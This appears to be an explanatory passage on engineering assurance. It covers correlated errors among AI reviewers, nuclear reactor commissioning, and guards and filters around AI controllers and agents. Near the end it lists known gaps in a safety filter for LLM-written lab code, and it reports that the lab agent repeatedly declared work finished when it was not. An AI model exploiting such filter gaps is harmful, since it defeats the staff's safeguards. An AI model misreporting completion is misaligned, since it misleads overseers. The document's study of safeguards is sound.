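(The Irvine program failed 936 times in all.)

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

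Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and cautioned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that the benefit of multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The study used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs written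 in different languages and by different agent systems shared failures, many of which came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The excess over chance was smaller than for the students, but the two groups of programs had different failure rates, so this is not good evidence that AI agents are more diverse than people.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

When GPT-5.5 misread a gripper's sensor, it made the mistake in both the control program and the properties used to check it. A company can easily ask several other language models to review an AI-written design, which seems sensible, but a different model would have helped here only if it had read the sensor correctly.

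In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used published answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models to another 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted various jobs. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Among the 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

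Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. A buyer who picks reviewers from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

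These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they aren't the overlap in the two-check calculation. Matching wrong answers are a problem for a design reviewer because they look like confirmation, whereas differing ones would at least reveal that something was wrong. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

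Random choice is also a lenient baseline, since exam writers choose some wrong answers to be tempting. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models had all answered "wrongly". All 37 gave the same answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others, apparently because the questions or their official answers were flawed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this similarity grows as models improve. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right, so they first had to remove that effect. If each of two independent models is right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% by chance. Suppose the actual figure is 91%. A simple measure of the excess is

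(observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of how confident each model was. They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The mistakes were more alike in the higher bands, on both of the benchmarks they used. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

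Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. These results are all correlational, as they acknowledge, and nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. The models date from early 2025 or before, and a multiple-choice exam differs greatly from an engineering review.

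Research from 2026 points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of short texts and asked whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

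*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many such judges are added. The task is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, for a task in which models chose the better of two answers.

Changing the type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that they tended to make the same errors. Shared training or overly literal reading might explain this, but so might unwritten conventions among the people who supplied the correct scores.

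### Why a partly independent reviewer is still useful

None of this makes a second reviewer worthless. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their errors have the correlation that Kohli measured, they will both miss

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%

This is more than four times the 1% that independence promises, but less than half of what one reviewer misses alone.

In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, Ron and colleagues also found a large benefit when they combined the 48 programs into all 17,296 possible groups of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been below one. However, 11,844 of the groups never failed, while the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average for a single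 program. A company with only one such group would need a trusted reference to find out whether its group was one of those that failed.

Kohli's panel of nine, by contrast, was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. This is partly a weakness of voting, since several judges with the same blind spot can outvote the one that is right. A design review can instead let any one reviewer's objection hold up the design. An extra reviewer can then reduce the number of missed flaws but not increase it. Extra reviewers also bring more false alarms. Two reviewers who each object to 10% of sound designs will together hold up between 10% and 20% of them.

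*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted errors this way, crediting a pair of reviews with every error that either found. Two reviews of the same type found 42.7% of the known errors, and replacing one with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing models, because this mixed pair was among the better of the possible combinations, and one AI system had produced all the documents and code under review.

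If every model on a review panel gets a task wrong, choosing among their answers cannot help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured the share of such tasks across 67 models. The share was close to zero for some multiple-choice tests but not for open-ended mathematics and programming, which are closer to engineering work. In those areas, estimating the share from how pairs of models overlap gave a figure that was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Testing reviewers two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is.

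### Evidence that two checks are independent

The most direct test is to give both reviewers the same designs with known flaws and count how many flaws both miss. With 1,000 flaws and reviewers who each miss 100, independent errors would produce about 10 joint misses and Kohli's correlation would produce about 45, a difference that is easy to detect. With 50 flaws and the same miss rate, the expected numbers are 0.5 and about 2, so a single joint miss would be weak evidence for either.

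This works for reviewers who miss one flaw in ten, but not for systems that have to be extremely reliable, where no feasible experiment can settle the question. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. The known flaws also have to resemble the ones that matter. Two reviewers may rarely miss the same ordinary programming slips and still both miss an effect that neither has encountered.

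Reviewers with the same blind spot can agree and all be wrong, so agreement between the reviewers is not evidence that they are independent. Tan recommends measuring how often models are right when they agree.

Engineers can also look for what the checks have in common. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers do not assume that separate copies or separate designs will fail independently, but search for causes that could disable all of them at once and change the design to remove those causes. Not long before Knight and Leveson wrote, an aircraft crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. For two AI reviewers, possible common causes would include the specification, the training data, the designer's explanation of the design, and any simulator or test program that both rely on.

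Using a second model from a different company removes few of these shared errors, while a different source of evidence, such as a measurement or an outside simulator, removes more. Kodak's opticians had this kind of independence because they worked to the same specification as Perkin-Elmer but used templates of a different design. Hubble's mirror would almost certainly have failed their test.

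## Starting a new type of nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor cannot be fully tested before it first operates, unlike the Hubble telescope, which its builders could have tested whole on the ground at extra expense. Much of a reactor's behaviour appears only once it contains fuel and produces heat, and by then a serious mistake could contaminate the surrounding area. Operators therefore run the first operation as a long series of tests, each a little more demanding than the last.

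In the United States, the main guidance is *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises all countries in *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*. Neither guide is binding, but they describe much the same sequence of stages. The stages are separated by hold points, which the operator may not pass until designated people have reviewed and accepted the results so far.

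The NRC also wants the tests ordered so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For instance, the emergency shutdown system has to be shown to work before operators start the first chain reaction.

### Tests without fuel

Engineers first test individual parts. They check that each pump turns in the right direction, time the valves, and load the cranes to 125% of their rated capacity. Then they test whole systems and, where practical, simulate the equipment failures they expect during the plant's life.

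Some new reactor designs rely on valves operated by an explosive charge, so firing an installed valve would use it up. The NRC suggests testing the valve's firing circuit in place and setting off a sample of the charges. Engineers then have to infer that the remaining charges resemble the sample, as with the chips that researchers dissolved to photograph them.

Cold tests follow, in which the operator pumps pressurized water through the plant to find leaks. In hot tests, the water reaches operating temperature and pressure, but the reactor still contains no fuel. The pipes expand and may vibrate or press against their supports in ways that can't be seen in a cold plant. The tests should last long enough for conditions to settle, because badly made or badly fitted parts often fail soon after they enter use.

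Operators have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before loading fuel and three months for tests afterward. The NRC expects operators to justify a much shorter schedule. Under the IAEA's guidance, operators should not load fuel until both they and the regulator have accepted the results of the pre-loading tests.

### Loading the fuel

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods, and in many reactors boron dissolved in the water, absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction from sustaining itself. The main danger during loading is that too much fuel or too little absorber will start a self-sustaining reaction by accident.

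The crew adds fuel in small amounts while instruments continuously count neutrons. Physicists have already predicted how the count should change with each addition. If the measurements differ from the predictions, the IAEA wants loading to stop until someone finds the reason and corrects any fault. The NRC lists other possible reasons to stop, including a broken neutron counter or a lost voice connection between the control room and the people handling the fuel.

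The rules also require at least two people to be present wherever anyone handles fuel, and they put a senior operator with no other duties in charge. Someone checks the position and orientation of every fuel assembly by eye. Staff who work on consecutive days should not normally work more than 12 hours in 24.

After loading the fuel, operators measure how long each control rod takes to drop into the core. They retest any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the average, even if it met the limit. An unusually slow drop may be the first sign of a fault that will get worse.

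### Predicting the first chain reaction

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is 0.9, then 100 neutrons lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out. The reaction sustains itself when *k* is 1, at which point the reactor is critical, and it grows when *k* is above 1.

Operators need neutrons to count before the reactor is critical, so they use a source that supplies them steadily. Each batch of *S* neutrons from the source has descendants, and the total is

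*S* × (1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*<sup>3</sup> + …) = *S* ÷ (1 − *k*)

The reactor therefore multiplies the source by *M* = 1/(1 − *k*). *M* is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US training handbook, describes a source that emits 1,000 neutrons per second, for which the neutron level is 2,500 per second at *k* = 0.6 and 71,400 at *k* = 0.986.

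A graph of *M* is a poor guide to the critical point, because the curve climbs ever more steeply without reaching any particular value. Its inverse, 1/*M*, is equal to 1 − *k* and falls to zero exactly when the reactor becomes critical. Operators seldom know the true strength of the source. As the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains, they use a ratio of count rates instead:

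1/*M* (relative) = initial count rate ÷ present count rate

This ratio starts at 1 whatever the initial value of *k*, and it still reaches zero at the critical point. In the following invented example, operators withdraw the control rods in steps. After each step, they draw a straight line through the last two points and see where it reaches zero.

| Rods withdrawn (cm) | Counts per second | Ratio | Forecast critical point (cm) |
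|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 1.00 | – |
| 50 | 70 | 0.80 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.56 | 217 |
| 150 | 175 | 0.32 | 217 |
| 175 | 280 | 0.20 | 217 |

Between 50 and 100 centimetres, for example, the ratio fell by 0.24. At that rate, the remaining 0.56 would take another 117 centimetres.

The first forecast, 230 centimetres, was 33 centimetres too far out because the rods had less effect at the start of their travel than later. Operators who trusted it and pulled the rods straight to that position would have passed the critical point without warning. Operators therefore pull the rods in small steps, make a new forecast after each one, and take even smaller steps as they near the critical point.

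If the counters had shown 350 counts per second instead of 175 at 150 centimetres, the ratio would have been 0.16, and the new forecast would have put the critical point at 170 centimetres, only 20 centimetres further on. The cause could have been too little boron in the water, some fuel of the wrong type, or a faulty counter. The IAEA instructs operators to shut the reactor down immediately after any unexpected change of this kind, without waiting to identify the cause, and not to proceed until they understand it.

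The NRC also asks for the critical position to be calculated in advance from the design. This calculation relies on a model of the core, while the graph relies on neutron counts, so a single mistake is unlikely to affect both forecasts. In Hubble's case, by contrast, the misplaced lens affected both the shaping and the testing of the mirror.

The graph is useless without a reliable count. The NRC wants at least half a count per second before start-up, with a signal more than twice the background noise. At that minimum rate, a minute of counting gives about 30 counts, with a random error of around 18%. A minute is long enough to detect a doubling but not a small change, so the procedure has to specify how long to count.

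Operators also limit how fast the reactor passes through the critical point. At the fastest rate the NRC recommends, power would grow about 2.7-fold every 30 seconds, which leaves people time to react. In case they don't, the automatic shutdown is set to its lowest threshold, around 5% to 20% of full power.

Operators starting other new systems could likewise write down a forecast, take a step small enough to be harmless if the forecast is wrong, and stop if it is. But reactor physicists know the governing equation, and the neutron count rises well before the reactor becomes dangerous. Other engineers may lack these advantages. For example, a control program with a rare fault may give no warning before it fails.

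### Raising the power

The reactor first runs at less than about 5% of full power. Operators measure how strongly each group of control rods suppresses the reaction and how the reaction responds to a change in water temperature. They also map the neutrons across the core, which can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place. Each measurement has a predicted value, and the safety analysis depends on many of these predictions.

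Operators then raise power in steps. The NRC recommends hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, while the IAEA gives 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% as typical levels. Before each increase, engineers use their measurements to estimate how hot the fuel would get if power overshot the next level and set off the automatic shutdown. They also reset the shutdown to trigger at no more than 20% above the next level, so that if their estimate is wrong, the control rods drop before power can rise much further.

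At some power levels, the operators deliberately disrupt the plant. At 10% to 20% power, they stop the turbine and cut off the outside electricity supply. At full power, they suddenly disconnect the generator from the grid. They also practise shutting the reactor down from outside the control room with the smallest permitted crew.

For these tests, the NRC wants predictions based on realistic values instead of the cautious ones in the safety analysis. Suppose the safety analysis allows a valve five seconds to close, and engineers expect it to take two. If the valve takes four seconds, it is within the limit, but something about it is not as the engineers thought. Comparing the result only with the five-second limit would miss this discrepancy.

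Starting at low power also makes early faults much easier to repair, because a reactor's fuel and equipment become more radioactive as it produces power.

Commissioning tests do not cover the worst accidents. Both guides rule out tests that nobody has analysed or that go beyond the assumptions of the safety analysis, and the IAEA also excludes tests that might damage the plant. A clean start-up, like any short run without failures, shows little about rare faults. US rules therefore require other evidence for a design that differs greatly from earlier reactors. The company can use analysis, tests or experience to demonstrate how each safety feature performs and how the features affect one another, provided it has enough data to check its computer models. Alternatively, it can test a prototype over a wide range of conditions, including specified accident sequences. The NRC may then require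 a more remote site or extra safety equipment for the prototype.

### Tests that only the first plant needs

Some tests of a new reactor check its design, so they don't have to be repeated at every plant that uses it. The AP1000, a design from the US company Westinghouse used at Vogtle 3 in Georgia, can cool itself in an emergency without pumps. Seven of its tests are for the first plant only, and two are for the first three plants. These tests include checking for vibration inside the reactor vessel and whether water circulates without pumps as predicted.

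The first AP1000s to run were in China. Sanmen 1 completed all nine tests, and Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 repeated the two that were required at each of the first three plants. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA), the hot tests of an AP1000 pause at seven temperatures, and the first three plants have to heat up and cool down one extra time for the special tests.

Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, originally planned to do the nine tests there as well. It later asked the NRC to accept the Chinese results, and the NRC agreed in four decisions between January 2019 and January 2020. The *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021), written by regulators from China, India and the United States for the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), reviews what happened. MDEP had earlier drawn up 21 conditions for relying on another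 plant's tests.

Most of the relevant conditions were met. The plants shared a design, and much of their equipment came from the same supplier. The NRC examined the test records, and its inspectors had watched several of the tests. Three conditions were not met: no independent panel of experts oversaw the tests, Westinghouse made no statement that other plants could safely omit them, and nobody considered the experience that Vogtle's operators would lose. Southern Nuclear decided to use the Chinese results only after the tests that precede fuel loading had finished, and by then a panel was hardly possible.

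MDEP concluded that the missing conditions were not necessary for safety. That may be right, but the reviewers included the Chinese and US regulators, who had overseen the plants and approved the arrangement. The reviewers also remarked, about a cost-benefit analysis, that "it always costs less not to do the test", and they proposed softening or deleting several of the conditions.

One condition sensibly limits the practice. Tests of whether a plant has been manufactured and installed correctly must always take place at that plant, because a test in China could not reveal a badly laid cable in Georgia.

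### What inspectors found at Vogtle 3

Vogtle 3 was the first reactor to start up under a newer US process that gives the company a single licence to build and operate, Utility Dive reported. Because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants permission to operate before the plant exists, the licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a result that the finished plant must achieve. The most serious problem that NRC inspectors found during Vogtle 3's construction was badly laid cables.

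The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains how the agency decided that Vogtle 3 had met the acceptance criteria in its license. The list shrank from 875 items to 398, partly because the NRC let Southern Nuclear merge some items and remove duplicates. Southern Nuclear reported on each item, and NRC staff read every report to check whether the company had given adequate grounds for its conclusion. This review did not show whether the work was sound. To check the work itself, inspectors concentrated on about 37% of the items, chosen for how much an inspection was likely to reveal.

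The inspectors made 121 findings and rated all but two as having very low significance. The two exceptions, from an inspection in July 2021, concerned electrical cables and their supports. Workers had laid some safety cables too close to other cables, where the specification for certain cabinets required a one-inch gap. Many supports, which have to survive an earthquake, also had defects. The NRC faulted Southern Nuclear for failing to find and correct these problems promptly.

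The gap between cables keeps a single cause, such as a fire, from disabling equipment meant to work independently. Cables that touch still carry current and the backup system still starts, so an ordinary functional test can't reveal a missing gap, and an inspector has to look for it.

Neither of the two findings affected the required result of any item on the agreed list. The list was useful, but inspectors found the most serious defects through their broader inspection of construction work. Southern Nuclear traced the failures to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality rules, and inspectors accepted its corrections in March 2022.

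The dates show how long the sequence can take:

| Date | Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Cold tests completed |
| July 2021 | Hot tests completed |
| July 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports all 398 items complete |
| August 2022 | NRC clears the plant to load fuel |
| October 2022 | Fuel loading |
| March 2023 | First self-sustaining chain reaction |
| July 2023 | Commercial operation |

Start-up after fuel loading took about nine months, whereas earlier operators had typically allowed at least three. Some of the delay came from faults that the tests exposed, as they were meant to. A pipe in the cooling system vibrated and needed more support before the reactor could start. Later, a seal that keeps hydrogen inside the electrical generator deteriorated, and engineers had to repair it before commercial operation.

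### Fuel damage at Taishan 1

Taishan 1, in southern China, was the first reactor of the European EPR design to operate. It passed its commissioning tests and entered commercial service in December 2018. After its first refuelling, radioactive gases began to build up in the cooling water, which meant that some of the metal tubes holding the fuel were leaking. In June 2021, Chinese authorities estimated that about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged tubes. They said the radioactivity was within the permitted limits and none had escaped to the surroundings. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July and restarted it in August 2022.

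Investigators linked the damage to wear. Small springs hold each fuel rod in place as water rushes past, and some of the springs had broken, so the rods could rub against their supports. Such damage may take many months at power to develop, but power ascension usually takes only a few. Commissioning engineers could measure vibration in the new core, but they could not observe the effects of more than a year of radiation and fast-flowing water on the springs.

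The instruments did work. The NRC's guide asks operators to check at 25% and 100% power that they can detect leaking fuel, and to record how the healthy plant behaves so that later changes stand out. These preparations don't prevent slow damage, but they let operators discover it while only a few rods are leaking.

The operator EDF applied this lesson to a later plant before it started. It ordered some fuel assemblies with more durable springs for Flamanville 3, an EPR in France that first loaded fuel in 2024. A company that orders several copies of a new machine at once may not get this chance, because the later copies may already be running when the first one shows wear.

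### Four chain reactions by a deadline

In 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to authorise three advanced reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The department announced in 2026 that the third had reached criticality at the start of July, and a fourth followed on 4 July.

| Reactor | Company | First criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Early June |
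| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Mid-June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | About 1 July |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July |

The Department of Energy (2026) used the phrase "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration" for the results from Aalo-X, Mark-0 and Ward 250. At zero power, the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test shows that the fuel and control rods match the physics calculations closely enough for operators to start the reaction and hold it steady. This is an achievement for a new design, and zero power is the safest stage to discover a mistake in the calculations.

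In the IAEA's sequence, however, first criticality is the third of five stages with nuclear fuel, followed by low-power tests and power ascension. Operators can find out only at higher power whether the cooling system carries away the heat, whether hot parts expand as expected, and how the plant responds when a pump stops or the turbine trips. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) accordingly used the words "Now comes the hard part" as its heading.

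The Department of Energy authorises the pilot reactors itself, so they do not need an NRC licence for these tests, and the NRC's hold points do not automatically apply. The NRC also wrote its guide for water-cooled plants, and some of the guide's tests would need changes to suit a design like Ward 250. *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (Patel, 2026) reports that the reactor uses a different kind of fuel, small coated particles known as TRISO.

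The order set a date for reaching one stage, whereas under the NRC's guide each stage depends on accepted results from the one before, and an unusually short schedule should be justified. A deadline puts pressure on the person who has to decide whether an unexpected neutron count is a reason to stop. It does not prove that anyone skipped a test, and the developers may have approached criticality as carefully as any commercial operator.

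## AI controllers on real machines and release in stages

Reactor operators raise the power in small steps, with an automatic shutdown set just above each new level. Engineers can introduce an AI controller to a machine in a similar way, if a simpler system can take over when the controller goes wrong. In a well-known trial on a fusion device in Switzerland, an ordinary controller started each experiment and then handed over to a neural network trained only in simulation.

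### A plasma controller trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to keep plasma away from its walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) described a controller for the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne. The researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind and at the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV.

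Engineers normally write a separate controller for each of several quantities, such as the plasma's height and its electric current, and repeat much of the work for every new plasma shape. DeepMind's single network read 91 magnetic and current sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second. It was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Training usually took one to three days, with up to 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The team then loaded the network onto TCV without further adjustment.

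The simulator was not exact, and Degrave and colleagues knew only the likely ranges of some quantities. For each simulated run, they chose new random values for the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and the distribution of its current, within ranges drawn from earlier experiments. The network never received these values, so it had to learn behaviour that worked for all of them. The team also simulated the noise, delays and voltage errors of the real equipment.

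The researchers trained the network to avoid regions where they knew the simulator was poor, by ending any simulated run that entered one and applying a large penalty. They used the same approach for a fault in TCV's power supplies, which sometimes stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. They penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to apply a higher voltage when it reversed a current. This is a sensible way to use a doubtful simulator, because errors in a region the machine never enters do no harm, but it deals only with known errors.

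In the basic test, the network took over after 0.09 seconds, raised the plasma current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and brought the current down again. The current was typically off by 620 amperes and the plasma's outline by 0.75 centimetres, within the goals of 5,000 amperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network held steady a plasma so tall and unstable that a small vertical drift would otherwise have grown 2.7-fold in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. It also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

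A program reconstructs the outline from magnetic readings, typically to within 1 centimetre, so the reported error of 0.75 centimetres is smaller than the uncertainty in the outline it was measured against. The reconstruction also assumes the same balance of forces as the simulator, so a mistake in that assumption could affect both. Cameras that the controller did not use provide a cruder but more independent check, and one of their pictures shows the two plasmas. Degrave and colleagues ran one controller twice with similar results, but two runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

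### What protected the tokamak

During training, a simulated run ended with a penalty if it broke one of the machine's operating limits, for example by putting too much current through a coil. The network learned to keep within the limits, which made violations less likely but did not rule them out. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers may still cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that can damage the vessel. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

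A December 2023 conference talk, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the same route from simulator to TCV. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on SPARC, a much more powerful tokamak then under construction in Massachusetts. A new machine is a harder case than TCV. Its designers can supply the coil positions and sensor properties, but it has no earlier experiments from which to take the simulator's ranges.

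### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the general idea of a fallback controller. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the design, known as Simplex, as a way to combine the safety of one controller with the features of another. A complicated controller runs the machine most of the time. A simple, well-checked run-time guard watches it and switches to a simple, trusted controller before the machine crosses a limit.

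Sorting a list is an easy example. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a second program checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the original list instead, so the final list is always right, whoever wrote the fast program. Guarding a machine is harder because a bad movement can't be discarded like a bad list. The guard has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover.

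Suppose an AI system drives a cart towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The brakes start to work 0.2 seconds after the guard's command and slow the cart by 5 m/s². The cart then needs

10 × 0.2 + 10<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

to stop, so the guard must act before less than 12 metres remain. A guard that waited until the cart was 5 metres away would be useless. The cart would cover 2 of those metres before the brakes worked, and would hit the wall at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 3), or about 8.4 metres per second. If the guard reads the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel another metre between readings, and the guard has to act at 13 metres.

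The 12-metre figure also depends on the floor. If water on the floor halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the cart needs 22 metres to stop. A guard that still acted at 12 metres would meet its specification, but the cart would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker braking, but the guard will then interrupt the AI controller more often when nothing is wrong.

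With a guard, as with the separate protection in British nuclear plants, engineers have to prove much less about the main controller. Suppose the AI controller steers the cart towards the wall once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails on one such occasion in 10,000. The cart then hits the wall about once in 10 million hours. Tests of the guard have to include the situations the AI controller creates, which may be stranger than the ones a test engineer would choose. The guard also needs its own distance sensor, because a shared sensor that overstated the distance by 5 metres would mislead both the controller and the guard.

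A guard can check plans as well as movements. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on benchmark problems that involve scheduling batteries and power stations. An AI system proposes several steps at a time. A checking program simulates them and rejects the first step that would break a limit, along with every step after it. A second check cuts off steps that are safe but too expensive. If no step survives, a slower trusted program supplies the next one.

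One language model broke a limit in 98% of trials when it controlled the battery directly, but never did so with the guard in place. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a program that used details of how the guard worked to try to cause violations. It caused none, and the trusted program ended up in control throughout. With a more useful language model, the guarded system solved a power station problem nearly three times as fast as the trusted program alone, at 2.1% extra cost. All of these systems were simulated, so the guard had an accurate model of them.

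### Laboratory scripts that run in simulation first

At Duke University, an AI agent writes control programs for a physics laboratory, and software runs each program in simulation before it is allowed to run on the equipment. The laboratory uses electric fields to hold single charged atoms and molecules, called ions, in a vacuum and manipulates them with lasers. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built the system around Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, and describe it in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*.

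The agent can send commands only through a filter. The filter first rejects scripts that contain forbidden kinds of instruction. It then runs the script on a simulated copy of the control hardware, records every operation, and compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the laboratory's staff have set for that device. If all are within the limits, the filter issues a single-use permit for that exact command. No language model takes part in the decision. If the simulation is inconclusive, the filter sends the script to a person.

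With this arrangement, the agent wrote five stages of calibration for the ion trap and needed the operator's advice on only one. It also worked out how to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply, which preserved the ion's quantum signal for about eight times as long. It needed repeated advice on this task, partly because it kept declaring the work finished when it wasn't. The instrument that produced the cancelling field was not part of the simulation, so a person had to authorise its use.

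Wang and colleagues then attacked a second installation of the filter, at the University of Maryland, with 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests. The filter blocked every direct attempt to push a configured device past its limit, and it accepted all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the collection. Some other scripts got through, and Wang and colleagues describe the limits of the protection in detail:

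- The first check recognises familiar kinds of misuse, but a program can express the same operation in many ways.
- The simulation does not reproduce every feature of the devices.
- One route allows a script to run before its review.
- If staff tighten a limit, earlier approvals stay valid until somebody cancels them.
- The filter checks whether a script stays within the limits, not whether the experiment makes sense.

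The staff also have to think of limits on combinations, because two lasers may each be within their own limit and still overheat a component that both strike. Wang and colleagues describe the filter as blocking devices for which nobody has set limits, but they also list such devices among the cases that pass. A laboratory should test how the filter handles these devices before relying on it.

The most important limit is that the simulation follows only one path through a script that reacts to measurements, because the simulated light detector always reports zero. With 30 yes-or-no measurements, there could be more than a billion paths. The calibration scripts avoided this problem because they fixed all their operations in advance. The TCV controller could not have been usefully checked this way, since each of its commands depends on the latest readings. A machine of that kind needs a safeguard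 that monitors it while it runs.

### Three proposals for releasing AI systems in stages

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, so engineers need a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. This is seldom possible for a neural network. In Tan's summary, their answer is that the rest of the system should compensate for a part that engineers can only weakly assure, for example with a strongly assured guard or a second system of a different design. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

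This is the most practical proposal because engineers can apply it now to a single machine. Safety then depends on the guard, which has to be simple enough for people to understand thoroughly.

In 2014, Steve Omohundro proposed building up to powerful AI systems through a series of limited ones. He compared the early systems to the wooden scaffolding that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself. These early systems would come with proofs that they run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down under specified conditions. People would then use them to design less restricted successors and to prove those successors safe.

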